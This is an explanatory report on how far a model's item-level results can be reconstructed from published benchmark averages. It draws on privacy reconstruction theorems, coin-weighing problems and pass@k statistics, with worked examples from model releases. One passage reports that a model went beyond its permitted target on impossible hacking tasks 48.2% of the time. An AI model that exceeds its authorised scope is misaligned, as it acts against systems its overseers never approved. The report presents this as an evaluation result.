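# How Much of an AI Model's Hidden Behaviour Can Be Reconstructed from Published Evaluation Scores

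## Scores, items and the question of recovering one from the other

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and outside testers give an AI model to measure what it can do. Some benchmarks are exams in mathematics or chemistry. In others, the model has to repair software or operate a computer, and safety tests check whether it stays within the limits it was given. Graders mark each answer, and the developer publishes an average, such as 84% of questions correct or 2.4% of tasks ending in an unsafe action. Customers, regulators and outside researchers mostly see only the average.

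Two models with the same average score can fail on entirely different questions, and for many purposes this difference matters more than the score. A hospital considering a model that scores 84% would want to know whether the questions it got wrong include those about drug doses. Whether an outsider can work this out from published averages is partly a mathematical problem and partly a statistical one. Much of the mathematics comes from research on data privacy, since census offices and hospitals have long published averages of records they want to keep secret.

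### From answers to a score

An item is one question or task in a test. If the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the marks, in order, form the model's correctness vector. On a five-item test it might be (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), which gives an aggregate score of 3/5, or 60%. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, write the result of model f on item z as s(f, z) and define the score as the mean of s(f, z) over the items. Stacking the vectors of many models gives a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. A published file with such rows is an item-level record.

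Someone who has only the score, and who knows n, can write down

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = n × score,

where each x is an unknown mark. That is one linear equation in n unknowns. The unknowns can only be 0 or 1, which helps, though not by much. If a model passes 400 items out of 500, about 10¹⁰⁷ different correctness vectors fit the equation. Put in terms of information, the score picks out one of 501 possible counts, which takes about 9 bits, while the vector can hold up to 500.

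An average score gives one equation over the item scores, which determines all of them only when the average is the highest or lowest possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model of that name, lists a score of 100.0% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. An average can reach its maximum only if every entry does, so this score determines the whole vector. For any score between the extremes, the outsider needs more equations over the same items, and the reconstruction theorems concern how many are enough and how accurate they have to be.

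Real scores complicate the equation a little. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, most capability scores are averages over five trials, so each unknown becomes a pass rate (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) and the equation stays linear. Partial credit has the same effect. OpenAI's scores are harder to handle because they are "the maximum at any effort", the best average among several settings of how long the model reasons. Each setting has its own correctness vector, and the equation holds for whichever setting scored highest.

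### What a model release publishes

Developers now publish many of these averages at once. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, count 40 rows of language benchmarks in the release of Qwen3.5 and 43 in that of Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows. Anthropic's system card is more than 200 pages long.

The number of scores in a release is a poor guide to how much can be reconstructed. Forty scores on forty separate tests give forty equations with no unknowns in common, so each test's vector of item results is as undetermined as it would be with one score. Several scores over the same items are more useful, and releases contain some of these. Developers report a test with and without tools, or on a subset of its tasks; Anthropic gives two scores for the coding benchmark FrontierCode, "Extended" and "Main". Test makers sometimes add breakdowns.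 *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions and reported accuracy by subject, along with separate results for the questions without images. A score for each subject splits one long equation into several shorter ones, which leave fewer possible combinations of item results.

Developers usually leave out the item-level record, and they can also leave the list of items uncertain. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding programs from their compiled form, because the original programs did poorly on the hidden checks. The reason is sensible, but a reader who multiplies the score by 200 instead of 166 gets the wrong count. Eight of the 40 rows on OpenAI's page are labelled "internal", so an outsider who recovered the item-level results for those rows would have no questions to match them to.

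Third parties publish some of the missing item-level results. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes results on individual questions from Humanity's Last Exam for 19 models and 1,792 questions, covering 39% of the possible model-question pairs. These results don't need to be reconstructed. The lab stores an identifier in place of each question's text because access to the questions is restricted.

### Three different things to recover

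An outsider may want to know which of the 500 questions on a published test the model failed. Recovering most of that list from aggregate scores is reconstruction. The run has already happened, and the published scores directly constrain what its item results could be. With enough scores over the same items, algebra can determine these results without any theory of how AI models behave.

OpenAI's comparison table has no entry for Claude Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and no other row includes those tasks, so the missing score can't be calculated from the table. It can only be estimated from regularities across models, such as a tendency for models with similar scores in coding and mathematics to score alike on other tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attempt this kind of estimation, called score prediction, with a public matrix of scores, and the results have some error.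 Filling the gap with a score published elsewhere can also mislead. Anthropic reports 77.9% for Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit, but OpenAI notes that Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading, and OpenAI's own row covers only the tasks that work offline.

Hidden behaviour also includes behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible hacking task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, did so 48.2% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0.0% of the time. Astra's result on every item of that test can be reconstructed from its score of zero, but it might behave differently when the temptation takes another form. If an untried question comes from the same pool as the test questions, the average score is a reasonable guess at the result. For an input unlike anything in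 the tests, there may be no equation to solve and no pattern across models to use, in which case neither reconstruction nor score prediction applies.

### Subtracting one score from another

The simplest inference needs only two scores over overlapping items. In an invented example, a model scores 80.0% on a test of 500 items, and its developer also reports 82.0% on a subset of 477. The first score corresponds to 400 passes and the second to 391, since 390 would round to 81.8% and 392 to 82.2%. The model therefore passed 9 of the 23 items outside the subset. This unpublished score of 39% is less than half of either published one.

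In general, if a model scores b on n items and a on m of them, its score on the rest is (n × b − m × a) / (n − m). The outsider now knows that the model passed 9 of a group of 23 items, but not which 9. Of the 10¹⁰⁷ vectors that fitted the first score, roughly one in 100,000 also fits the second, which leaves about 10¹⁰². Subtraction reveals the result on a single item only if the subset leaves out exactly one item, or if the model passed all or none of the items left out.

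The formula also multiplies any error in the subset's score by m / (n − m), which is about 21 here. If the 82.0% came from a second run in which the model happened to score one point higher, the 39% is wrong by about 21 points. The result is meaningful only if both scores come from the same run, with the same grading.

In a real example, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports its model's scores on the full set of Humanity's Last Exam and on the text-only questions, with and without tools such as web search. It gives no item counts, but Phan and colleagues put the full set at 2,500 questions, and *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a paper on research agents, puts the text-only subset at 2,158. That leaves 342 questions with images, or 13.7%, in line with the "around 14%" that Phan and colleagues state. With 2,500 questions, a percentage rounded to one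 decimal place fits two or three different counts of correct answers, so subtracting the text-only count from the full count gives a range for the number of image questions the model answered correctly.

| | Full set | Text only | Image questions, by subtraction | Image questions, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 30.1% (752–753 passes) | 31.5% (679–680) | 72–74 of 342 (21.1–21.6%) | 21.3% |
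| With tools | 50.2% (1,254–1,256 passes) | 51.8% (1,117–1,118) | 136–139 of 342 (39.8–40.6%) | 39.8% |

The Kimi Team also published the image scores, so the method can be checked here, and it works. Adding the image score narrows the possible counts further. Without tools, a score of 21.3% on the 342 image questions can only mean 73 passes. With tools, 39.8% can only mean 136, and just one combination of counts fits all three percentages: 1,254 passes overall, 1,118 on text and 136 on images. At least 63 image questions therefore went from fail to pass when the model had tools, though the questions can't be identified from the scores.

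These exact counts assume a single run. The model card, in the copy hosted by the cloud company DeepInfra, lists averages over 32 runs for two mathematics contests and over 8 for a science test, but gives no number of runs for Humanity's Last Exam. If Moonshot averaged several runs for that exam too, the average number of passes need not be whole, and subtraction places the image score without tools between 20.6% and 21.9%.

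The same report lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 37.5% on the full set and 38.4% on text. These scores imply that it answered 108 to 110 of the image questions correctly, or about 32%, a figure the report does not print. This inference is much less reliable than the one for Kimi K2.5, because the Kimi Team took many of its competitors' scores from public sources and nothing shows that these two come from one run. A one-point difference between runs in the text score would change the inferred image score by about six points. Subtraction would be more misleading for DeepSeek-V3.2, in the next column. Its 25.1% in the full-set row is a text-only score, which the team indicates with a mark. A reader who missed the mark would credit DeepSeek-V3.2 with about a quarter of the image questions, on which it has no result.

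Rescoring one set of answers avoids the problem of separate runs. The testing company Vals AI did this in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks that touch on biology or hacking, so Vals AI let two older Claude models take over when it refused. This happened on 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench. The score was 22.90%, and it fell to 10.69% when Vals AI counted those 195 tasks as failures. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 passes, so 32 of the 195 assisted tasks passed (16%), compared with 28 of the 67 that Fable 5.1 handled alone (42%).

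So two published scores yield a third that is well above both. The 42% is not a reliable measure of the model's ability on SRE Bench, because it covers only the 67 tasks that provoked no refusal, and those may well be easier. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the assisted tasks also had a lower pass rate than the rest, but by a smaller margin. The score there dropped from 85.02% to 79.03% over 267 tasks, 23 of them assisted, which means that 16 of the 23 were passed (70%), against 211 of the other 244 (86%).

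### The comparison with data privacy

Privacy researchers call recovering a value by subtraction a differencing attack. If a firm publishes the average salary of its 50 employees, and also the average of the 49 who are not the director, anyone can compute the director's salary. Statistical offices guard against this by withholding figures for small groups, rounding, or adding random noise, because the people in the records have a claim to secrecy that a successful reconstruction would breach.

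The hidden list behind a benchmark score describes a product, which has no claim to privacy comparable to a citizen's, and people who rely on a model have good reason to want its wrong answers known. A theorem showing that too many accurate tables can expose census records therefore gives a model's auditor reason to hope that published scores can reveal those answers. Coarse rounding and a lack of breakdowns protect citizens in a census, but in a model release they protect the developer from scrutiny, whether or not anyone intended that.

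Some secrecy still has a purpose. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions to detect models that have overfitted to the public ones, and publishing those questions would ruin the check. This is a reason to hide the questions, but a much weaker reason to hide the marks. The Stanford record shows that one can be published without the other.

In much of privacy theory, the attacker chooses which averages to ask for, while the reader of a model release gets only those the developer picked. But anyone with access to the model and the questions can rerun the test and record every result, whereas nobody can repeat a census interview to check a reconstructed answer. The new correctness vector will differ somewhat from the one behind the published score, because models do not answer identically each time. Outsiders also cannot always rerun a test, because they do not have the questions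 in a company's internal tests, and Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to customers it has vetted.

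## What the reconstruction theorems say about benchmark scores

Subtracting one score from another gives the number of passes in the part of the test that the two don't share. An outsider with many overlapping scores can keep comparing them until they know whether the model passed each item. Mathematicians worked out in the 1960s how many exact scores this takes, and privacy researchers have shown since 2003 that inexact scores can also be enough. These results assume that the outsider chooses which items go into each score. A reader of a model release can't choose them, and on a typical benchmark this is a far bigger obstacle than rounding.

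### Exact scores and the coin-weighing problem

*On Two Problems of Information Theory* (Erdős and Rényi, 1963) includes a problem about counterfeit coins. Some of n coins are false and lighter than the rest, and a scale shows the total weight of any group. The weights of a true coin and a false coin are known, so each weighing reveals how many false coins the group contains. The problem is to identify every false coin in as few weighings as possible. The coins correspond to test items, the false coins to items the model failed, and each weighing to a score on a subset of the test.

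Three scores are enough to reconstruct a model's passes and failures on four items. Suppose the scores count the passes in the groups {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}, and the counts are 2, 1 and 2. Item 1 is in all three groups and every other item is in two, so the model must have passed item 1 for the counts to add up to an odd number, 5. Subtracting that pass from each count leaves 1, 0 and 1. The zero means that the model failed items 3 and 4, so the other pass must be item 2. Similar reasoning recovers any of the 16 possible pass/fail vectors. Three scores on non-overlapping groups can't do this, because one group has to contain at least two of the four items, and if the model passed only one of them, the score doesn't show which.

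If every combination of marks is possible, specifying the correctness vector takes n bits. A count over m items has m + 1 possible values, from 0 to m, so it carries at most log₂(m + 1) bits. Since m is at most n, reconstructing the vector requires at least n / log₂(n + 1) counts for any n, or 101 counts for a test of 1,000 items.

The true requirement is about twice as large when all the subsets are fixed in advance. Erdős and Rényi proved that for large n it takes at least about 2n / log₂ n counts. Almost all combinations of marks on a large group of m items give a count within a small multiple of √m of m/2, so a typical count carries only about half the information it could in theory. They also showed that roughly 3.17n / log₂ n randomly chosen subsets are enough. *On a Combinatory Detection Problem I* (Lindström, 1964) matched the lower bound for large n with an explicit construction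 that uses 2ᵏ − 1 subsets to determine the marks on k × 2ᵏ⁻¹ items. For 1,000 items, the formula 2n / log₂ n gives about 200 scores, but it is an approximation for very large tests. At this size the construction needs about 250 (with k = 8, it uses 255 scores for 1,024 items).

A year later, Lindström's *On a Combinatorial Problem in Number Theory* (1965) gave a simpler construction that also covers marks with more than two values. Anthropic's five-trial averages involve such marks, because a model can pass each item zero to five times. Having six possible values instead of two raises the required number of scores by a factor of about 2.6.

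### Inexact scores

Published scores are rounded and sometimes wrong, so a method that needs exact counts has limited use. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that errors do not protect a hidden list if there are enough counts. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof of Dinur and Nissim's first result. Suppose an outsider has a count of passes for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of an n-item test, and each count is off by at most αn, where α is a small fraction. Then any vector of 0s and 1s that fits all the counts to within αn agrees with the true correctness vector on all but at most 4αn items.

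The proof is by contradiction.

1. Let b be the true vector and c another vector that fits every count to within αn. Suppose that b and c disagree on more than 4αn items.
2. On some of these items the model passed and c has a fail. On the others the model failed and c has a pass. One of these two groups must contain more than 2αn items. Call it D.
3. Within D, one vector has only 1s and the other only 0s. Their numbers of passes in D therefore differ by the full size of D, which is more than 2αn.
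4. D is a subset of the test, so the outsider has a count for it. That count is within αn of b's number, because no count is off by more, and within αn of c's number, because c fits. The two numbers are then at most 2αn apart, which contradicts step 3.

The outsider doesn't need to know D. If every subset has a count, each badly wrong candidate will contradict at least one of those counts.

If each count is off by up to 5% of n, the theorem guarantees that the outsider recovers 80% of the marks. That would be alarming for a hospital database, but it is less impressive for a benchmark on which the model scores 90%, because marking every item as a pass is already about 90% accurate. The guarantee improves on that guess only if 4α is below 0.1, so the counts must be accurate to within 2.5% of n. On a test where the model passes half the items, the guarantee still improves on guessing if the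 errors are below 12.5% of n.

The number of counts is a bigger problem, because a test of 500 items has about 10¹⁵⁰ subsets, too many for anyone to publish a score for each.

### Fewer scores and the square-root limit

Dinur and Nissim's second result replaces the 2ⁿ subsets with a manageable number of random ones. The outsider gets counts for subsets that include each item with probability one half, and treats the unknown marks x₁ to xₙ as numbers anywhere between 0 and 1. A count a with an error of at most E gives two inequalities:

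a − E ≤ (sum of the x's in the subset) ≤ a + E.

Linear programming, a standard technique, can find values that satisfy these inequalities in reasonable time, even with thousands of unknowns. The outsider then rounds each x to 0 or 1. Dinur and Nissim's original proof used on the order of n log² n subsets, and later work reduced this to the order of n. With high probability, the number of wrong marks is at most a constant times E², which is a small share of the test only if E is well below √n.

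The square root arises because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a candidate vector is wrong on k items, half of them in each direction. Over a random subset, most of these mistakes offset one another, so the candidate's count typically differs from the true count by only about √k / 2. If the published counts have errors of size E, they can rule out candidates with many more than E² mistakes, because √k is then much larger than E. Candidates with fewer mistakes can remain consistent with the published counts.

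In *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, Dwork and Yekhanin use n fixed subsets instead of random ones. Each subset contains half of the items, and the subsets are arranged so that a Fourier transform turns the counts back into marks. This takes on the order of n log n steps, compared with a worst case of about n⁵ for linear programming. Writing out the constants in their proof gives at most about 16E² wrong marks when no count is off by more than E.

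No better algorithm could remove the limit altogether. Cohen and colleagues consider computing every count from a random half of the records and scaling it up. This is like a developer running the model on half of the items and reporting the results as scores on the full test. Sampling theory implies that a number of subset counts exponential in n would still be accurate to within 5% of n. But the counts contain no information about the skipped items, so if the marks were coin flips, no method could get more than about three quarters of all the marks right. With errors of that size, an outsider would therefore need a number of counts that grows exponentially with n to do better.

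Recent theory gives a similar result for marks that are not simply 0 or 1. *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (Filmus, Moran and Nesterova, 2026) considers an unknown point with d real-valued coordinates, which can fairly describe d pass rates averaged over several trials. An outsider may ask for any weighted sum of the coordinates, scaled so that the squared weights add up to 1, and an opponent may shift each answer by up to δ. Even with unlimited questions, the outsider's guess can still be √(2d/(d + 1)) × δ away from the truth, or about 1.41δ when d is large. The number of questions needed to get close to this limit grows exponentially with d. However, the theorem covers the worst errors an opponent could choose, and rounding errors are not chosen to mislead.

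### Badly wrong scores and badly chosen subsets

A score can be wrong by far more than rounding, as DeepSeek-V3.2's text-only result is if a reader takes it for a score on the full exam. Linear programming can tolerate a fair number of such errors if it looks for the marks with the smallest total discrepancy from the counts, rather than requiring every inequality to hold. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, found that this method works up to a sharp threshold, when about 23.9% of the reported sums are wrong. Below it, the wrong sums can be off by any amount, as long as the errors in the others are well under √n. Their proof uses sums with random weights drawn from a bell curve, whereas a benchmark score simply includes an item or leaves it out.

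An exhaustive search, though too slow to run in practice, works if the share of wrong answers is below one half and fails if it is exactly one half. Dwork and Yekhanin give the example of a database that answers half of the questions from the true list and the other half from a copy with every 0 and 1 swapped, so nobody could tell which list is the true one.

All of these methods depend on which subsets the scores cover. A table Q can represent the subsets, with a row for each score, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the score includes the item. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith, 2012) expresses this dependence through the table's least singular value, σ. If the marks change by a vector of length 1, the scores change by a vector of length at least σ. With m scores, each off by at most E, a least-squares fit rounded to 0s and 1s has at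 most 4mE²/σ² wrong marks. For suitably random subsets, σ is on the order of √m, so the bound is a constant times E², as before. When σ is zero, some change in the marks leaves every score unchanged, so even perfectly accurate scores don't help.

The table needs a stronger property if the method is to tolerate wild errors in some scores. De (2011), in *Lower bounds in differential privacy*, showed that the linear-programming method works for any table that forms a "Euclidean section", which roughly means that every change in the marks affects many scores to a similar degree. If a change affected only two or three scores, errors in those few could hide it.

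### The case of MMLU

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers have reported since 2020, has 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. Suppose a developer publishes a model's exact score in every subject, which is more detail than most releases offer. Readers could then work out how many questions the model got wrong in each subject, but usually not which ones.

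If the 57 subjects were all the same size, each would have about 246 questions, and its score would carry at most log₂(247), or just under 8 bits. Together the scores would carry at most about 450 bits, and the real limit is slightly lower because the subjects differ in size. Suppose the model scores 90% and each question had the same independent 10% chance of going wrong. Specifying whether one answer is right or wrong then takes 0.469 bits on average, and specifying all of them takes about 6,600 bits. The subject scores can supply at most 7% of this, and about 10¹⁹⁰⁰ vectors of right and wrong answers are consistent with them.

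Real errors have patterns, which make the vector easier to describe. For example, many models get hard questions wrong. But a reader has to learn those patterns from another source, such as other models' item-level records, and using them is prediction rather than reconstruction.

The subject scores also fail to reveal individual results because each question belongs to exactly one subject, a problem unrelated to the amount of information the scores contain. In any subject where the model passed some questions and failed others, swapping one pass with one fail leaves all 57 subject scores and the overall score unchanged. The table assigning questions to subjects therefore has a least singular value of zero. Unless a subject's score is perfect or zero, it gives no indication of which questions the model failed. For a model that scores 90%, the subject scores give the number of errors in law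 or chemistry but not their locations. They improve on the crude guess that the model passed everything only in subjects where it scored below 50%. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that a statistical office can release histograms, which count people in categories that don't overlap, with errors far below √n and still protect the individuals.

Breaking scores down by other labels as well as subject helps reconstruction, but how much depends on which scores the developer publishes. Suppose each question also has one of five difficulty levels and a label for the letter of the correct option, A to D. The developer could add five scores for difficulty and four for the letters, or publish a score for every combination of subject, difficulty and letter.

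| Published MMLU scores | Number of scores | Most they could carry | Likely content for a 90% scorer with unpatterned errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1 | 14 bits | 7 bits |
| By subject | 57 | 450 bits | 240 bits |
| By subject, by difficulty and by letter, separately | 66 | 560 bits | 280 bits |
| Every combination of the three | 1,140 | 4,300 bits | 2,300 bits |
| *Full correctness vector* | | | *6,600 bits* |

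The separate scores cover overlapping sets of questions, as the weighings in the coin-weighing solutions do, but there are far too few of them to determine every mark. Swapping the marks of two questions with the same subject, difficulty and answer letter changes none of the 66 scores. Some changes across questions with different labels also leave the scores the same. For example, if the model passed an easy law question and a hard chemistry question, and failed a hard law question and an easy chemistry question, all with the same answer letter, reversing all four marks would change no score.

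The 1,140 combined scores are much more informative because each covers only about 12 questions. A little over a quarter of these groups would have perfect scores, which would show that the model answered roughly 3,800 questions correctly. Because the groups don't overlap, however, comparing their scores can't reveal which of the dozen or so questions in each remaining group the model got wrong. As the groups get smaller, the breakdown comes closer to an item-level record.

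A breakdown by language adds unknowns as well as scores. If the developer has MMLU translated, each translated question is a new item with its own mark, since a model may answer a question correctly in English but not in Swahili. Scores for each language would overlap with scores for each subject across all languages, but with 14 languages there would be nearly 200,000 marks to recover.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues calculated how much crossing of labels is enough for reconstruction. In their setting, each record has d yes-or-no labels, and the publisher releases a table for every combination of k labels together with the hidden mark. If the labels are random enough and the errors small enough, reconstruction succeeds once d is somewhat larger than the k-th root of n, the number of records. For MMLU's 14,042 questions and three-way combinations, the cube root is about 24, but the formula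 leaves out constants and logarithms. Their least-squares method needs at least as many independent scores as questions, which takes 44 labels and 13,244 three-way tables.

Statistics other than subset scores can also help reconstruct the marks. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues observe that when each mark is 0 or 1, any published total that sums a separate contribution from each item gives a linear equation in the marks. If an item adds g(0) to the total for a fail and g(1) for a pass, its contribution is g(0) + x × (g(1) − g(0)), where x is its mark. A score that gives harder questions more weight has this form, as does the error rate of a simple rule for guessing which questions the model fails. A regression of success on question length also yields one linear equation per coefficient, because the fitted coefficients must satisfy equations that sum over all the items. These equations combine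 items from different subjects, which makes them more useful than another subject score, but a typical regression supplies only a handful of them.

### Rounding and repeated runs

Rounding a percentage to one decimal place changes it by at most 0.05 points. Across MMLU's 14,042 questions, this is about 7 questions, far below the square root of the total, which is about 118. Within a subject, the rounded score usually determines the exact number of correct answers. In a subject with 246 questions, for example, each question is worth about 0.4 points, so only one number of correct answers fits the rounded score. The same holds for any group of fewer than 1,000 questions.

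If a reader did have scores for the right subsets, rounding would cause few errors. Dwork and Yekhanin's method needs a number of items that is a power of two, so MMLU would have to be padded with dummy items to 16,384, and the developer would have to publish that many scores, most of them covering about 7,000 real questions each. Rounding changes a score of that size by at most about 3.5 questions. By the 16E² bound, no more than about 200 of the 14,042 recovered marks, or 1.4%, would be wrong, whereas a reader who assumed that the model passed every question would get 10% wrong. The bound assumes the worst possible combination of rounding errors. Ordinary rounding errors fall in both directions, and the method would probably recover every mark.

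Run-to-run noise can be much larger. A difference of 1 to 3 points between two runs is 140 to 420 questions on MMLU, which is above the square-root limit. Even the theorem that uses all 2ⁿ subsets would then allow the reconstruction to get between 560 and 1,680 marks wrong. At the upper end, it could make more errors than assuming that the model passed every question.

Chance alone should rarely produce such a difference on a test this long. If each question's result varies independently between runs, two runs of a model that scores 90% will usually differ by no more than 100 questions, or 0.7 points. But on a 500-question test, a 2-point gap can easily be luck. When two MMLU scores for the same model differ by 3 points, a change of prompt, settings or grading is a more likely explanation, and the two scores then measure different behaviour.

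This noise matters only to a reader who combines scores from different runs. If a developer runs MMLU once and computes the overall score and every breakdown from the same answers, all of the scores are exact for a single correctness vector, apart from rounding. But if a reader takes the overall score from a launch page and the subject scores from an independent tester, there may be no single vector that fits both.

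### Who chooses the subsets

The theorems' accuracy condition is easy to meet, at least for scores from one run, but developers don't publish scores on the subsets of questions the theorems require. Lindström's simpler construction would use 2,559 exact scores to determine which MMLU questions a model answered correctly, but those scores would cover strange, heavily overlapping sets of questions, and no developer has a reason to compute them. Developers pick categories that mean something to customers, and such categories are few and mostly separate. National statistical offices come closer to meeting the theorems' conditions because they publish many tables that cross the same people's age, sex and address in different ways. The US Census Bureau carried out a large reconstruction from such data in 2018.

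Comparisons between models could supply overlapping subsets without anyone designing them. Suppose an older model's item-level record is public, and a paper reports that a new model had the same result, pass or fail, on 87% of the test. The agreement rate and the new model's overall score together give the new model's number of passes on the items the older model passed. This subset overlaps with every subject. Erdős and Rényi also studied this form of the problem, in which an outsider learns how many places the hidden list shares with various known lists, and found the same lower bound of about 2n / log₂ n. Moran and Nesterova (2025), in *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries*, confirm that such comparisons and subset counts can replace each other with at most two extra questions each time. They also show that if every comparison is off by up to E items, the best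 guarantee from unlimited comparisons is between E and 2E wrong marks.

There are too few known lists to reconstruct much this way. Stanford's record for Humanity's Last Exam covers 19 models and 1,792 questions. By the counting argument, reconstructing 1,792 marks with no pattern would take at least 166 comparisons. Models also tend to fail the same hard questions, so their lists are similar and each new comparison adds less information than the last.

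An auditor who could request scores would be able to reconstruct much more. If a model scored 90% on MMLU, the auditor could ask for the number of errors in half of the questions, subtract it from the total to get the number in the other half, and keep splitting every group that still contains an error. *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale*, by Bshouty, states that this procedure takes about d log₂(n/d) requests to find d errors among n questions, or roughly 4,700 here. Bshouty's own algorithm covers many groups with each request, which reduces the main term of the formula to about 900. The developer would have to consult the item-level record to answer each request, so the auditor might as well ask for the record itself. Neither the requests nor the record would cover inputs outside the test.

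## What repeated runs and error bars reveal about the spread across items

A model that takes the same test twice usually passes some items on one run and fails them on the other. A correctness vector records the results of one run. A fuller description gives each item a probability p that the model passes it on a single try. Scores over repeated tries, and sometimes error bars, show how p is spread across the test. They show how many items the model always passes, never passes, or sometimes passes, but not which items those are. This is much less than reconstruction recovers, but it requires only a few published numbers.

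### Success over several tries

The ordinary score, pass@1, is the average of p over all items, written E[p]. If tries are independent, the model fails an item k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and passes it k times in a row with probability pᵏ. Averaging over the items gives two more scores:

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ], the chance of at least one success in k tries

all-k rate = E[pᵏ], the chance that all k tries succeed (many papers write this as pass^k)

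For two tries, the first formula becomes pass@2 = 2E[p] − E[p²]. A reader who has pass@1 and pass@2 can work out E[p²], then subtract the square of E[p] to get the variance of p. The table shows four invented tests on which a model's pass@1 is 50%.

| Items on the test | Variance of p | pass@2 | All-2 rate | pass@10 | All-10 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.5 | 0 | 75% | 25% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
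| Half always pass, half never do | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% always pass, 30% never do, 40% have p = 0.5 | 0.15 | 60% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Half have p = 0.89, half have p = 0.11 | 0.15 | 60% | 40% | 85% | 15% |

If a model scores 50% on single attempts and its pass@2 is 75%, every item must have p = 0.5. The model can then solve every item given enough tries, which the 50% score doesn't show, but nobody can rely on it for any single item. If pass@2 stays at 50%, the model always solves half of the items and never solves the rest, so more tries would reveal no further capability. It is perfectly reliable on the half it solves, though a user would need to know which items those are.

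If p is the model's chance of solving an item and its mean is 50%, a pass@2 of 60% gives E[p²] = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and a variance of 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. This variance fits a test where the model can't solve 30% of the items, but it also fits one where the model can solve every item occasionally.

Luck can also look like capability. On a multiple-choice test with four options, pure guessing gives a pass@10 of 94%.

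The spread also depends on the model's settings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true/false test on which p, the model's chance of passing an item, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so every p becomes 0 or 1. The average stays at 50%, but the variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Someone who saw only the zero-temperature results would conclude that the model could not pass half of the items, when it sometimes passes them at the normal setting.

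### Recovering the distribution from more scores

Adding pass@3 gives E[p³], adding pass@4 gives E[p⁴], and so on. Exact scores for k = 1 to K therefore determine the first K moments of p, which are the averages of p, p², …, pᴷ. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n tries per item determine the first n moments but, except in special cases, not the higher ones. Adding more items makes the estimates of those n moments more precise but doesn't determine any higher ones.

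The first few moments limit the shape of the distribution. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows that with t tries on each of a very large number of items, an outsider can recover the distribution to within about π/t, measured by how far the values of p would have to move on average. No method can guarantee an error below 1/(4t). The recovered distribution also helps interpret the results of single items. If a quarter of all items pass twice and a quarter fail twice, as in the table's first row, then nearly every p is close to 0.5, and an item that passed twice probably did so by luck.

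Noise makes the higher moments hard to use. The last two rows of the table have the same first three moments, so their scores are identical through pass@3, where both are 65%. At pass@4 they are 67.5% and 69.0%. Predicting whether pass@10 is 70% or 85% therefore depends on a gap of 1.5 points, which run-to-run noise can easily produce.

Converting one kind of score into the other magnifies errors further. To calculate the all-10 rate from the ten scores pass@1 through pass@10, a reader has to add and subtract them with weights as large as 252. Rounding each score to one decimal place can shift the result by up to 51 percentage points, and typically shifts it by about 12. The requirement that every p lie between 0 and 1 rules out many of the wrong answers. In Tian and colleagues' guarantee, the noise term grows roughly as 3ᵗ, and with five tries per item, getting it below 0.1 would take more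 than two billion items. Their method does much better than the guarantee on real data, but a developer who wants readers to know the all-10 rate should publish it directly.

Even a directly measured all-k rate is unreliable on a small test. *Bank-World* (2026), a banking benchmark, reports results for 25 tasks with eight tries each. Gemini leads Grok on the all-2 rate (24.4% to 16.4%) and the all-4 rate (12.9% to 6.0%), but trails on the all-8 rate (0% to 4%). The order changes because Grok passed one task on all eight tries and Gemini passed none on all eight.

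### What an error bar adds

Many scores come with a standard error, which describes how much the score would vary if the testers had drawn different items from the same pool. When the model tries each item once, Miller's formula for the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. A score of 50% on 500 items has a standard error of 2.2 points whether the model has a 50% chance of passing every item or always passes half of them and always fails the rest. The error bar therefore gives no information about the spread across items beyond what the score and n already provide. Readers can use it only to work out n, if the developer didn't report it.

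Repeated tries can make the error bar informative. If the model tries each item K times and the testers compute the standard error (SE) from the items' separate pass rates, then

SE² = (V + E[p(1 − p)]/K) / n,

where V is the variance of p. Since E[p(1 − p)] equals s(1 − s) − V, a reader can solve for V:

V = (K × n × SE² − s(1 − s)) / (K − 1).

If a model scores 50% on 500 items with five tries each, the standard error is 1.0 point when its chance of passing, p, is 0.5 on every item, 1.8 points when the variance of p across items, V, is 0.15, and 2.2 points when it either always passes or always fails each item.

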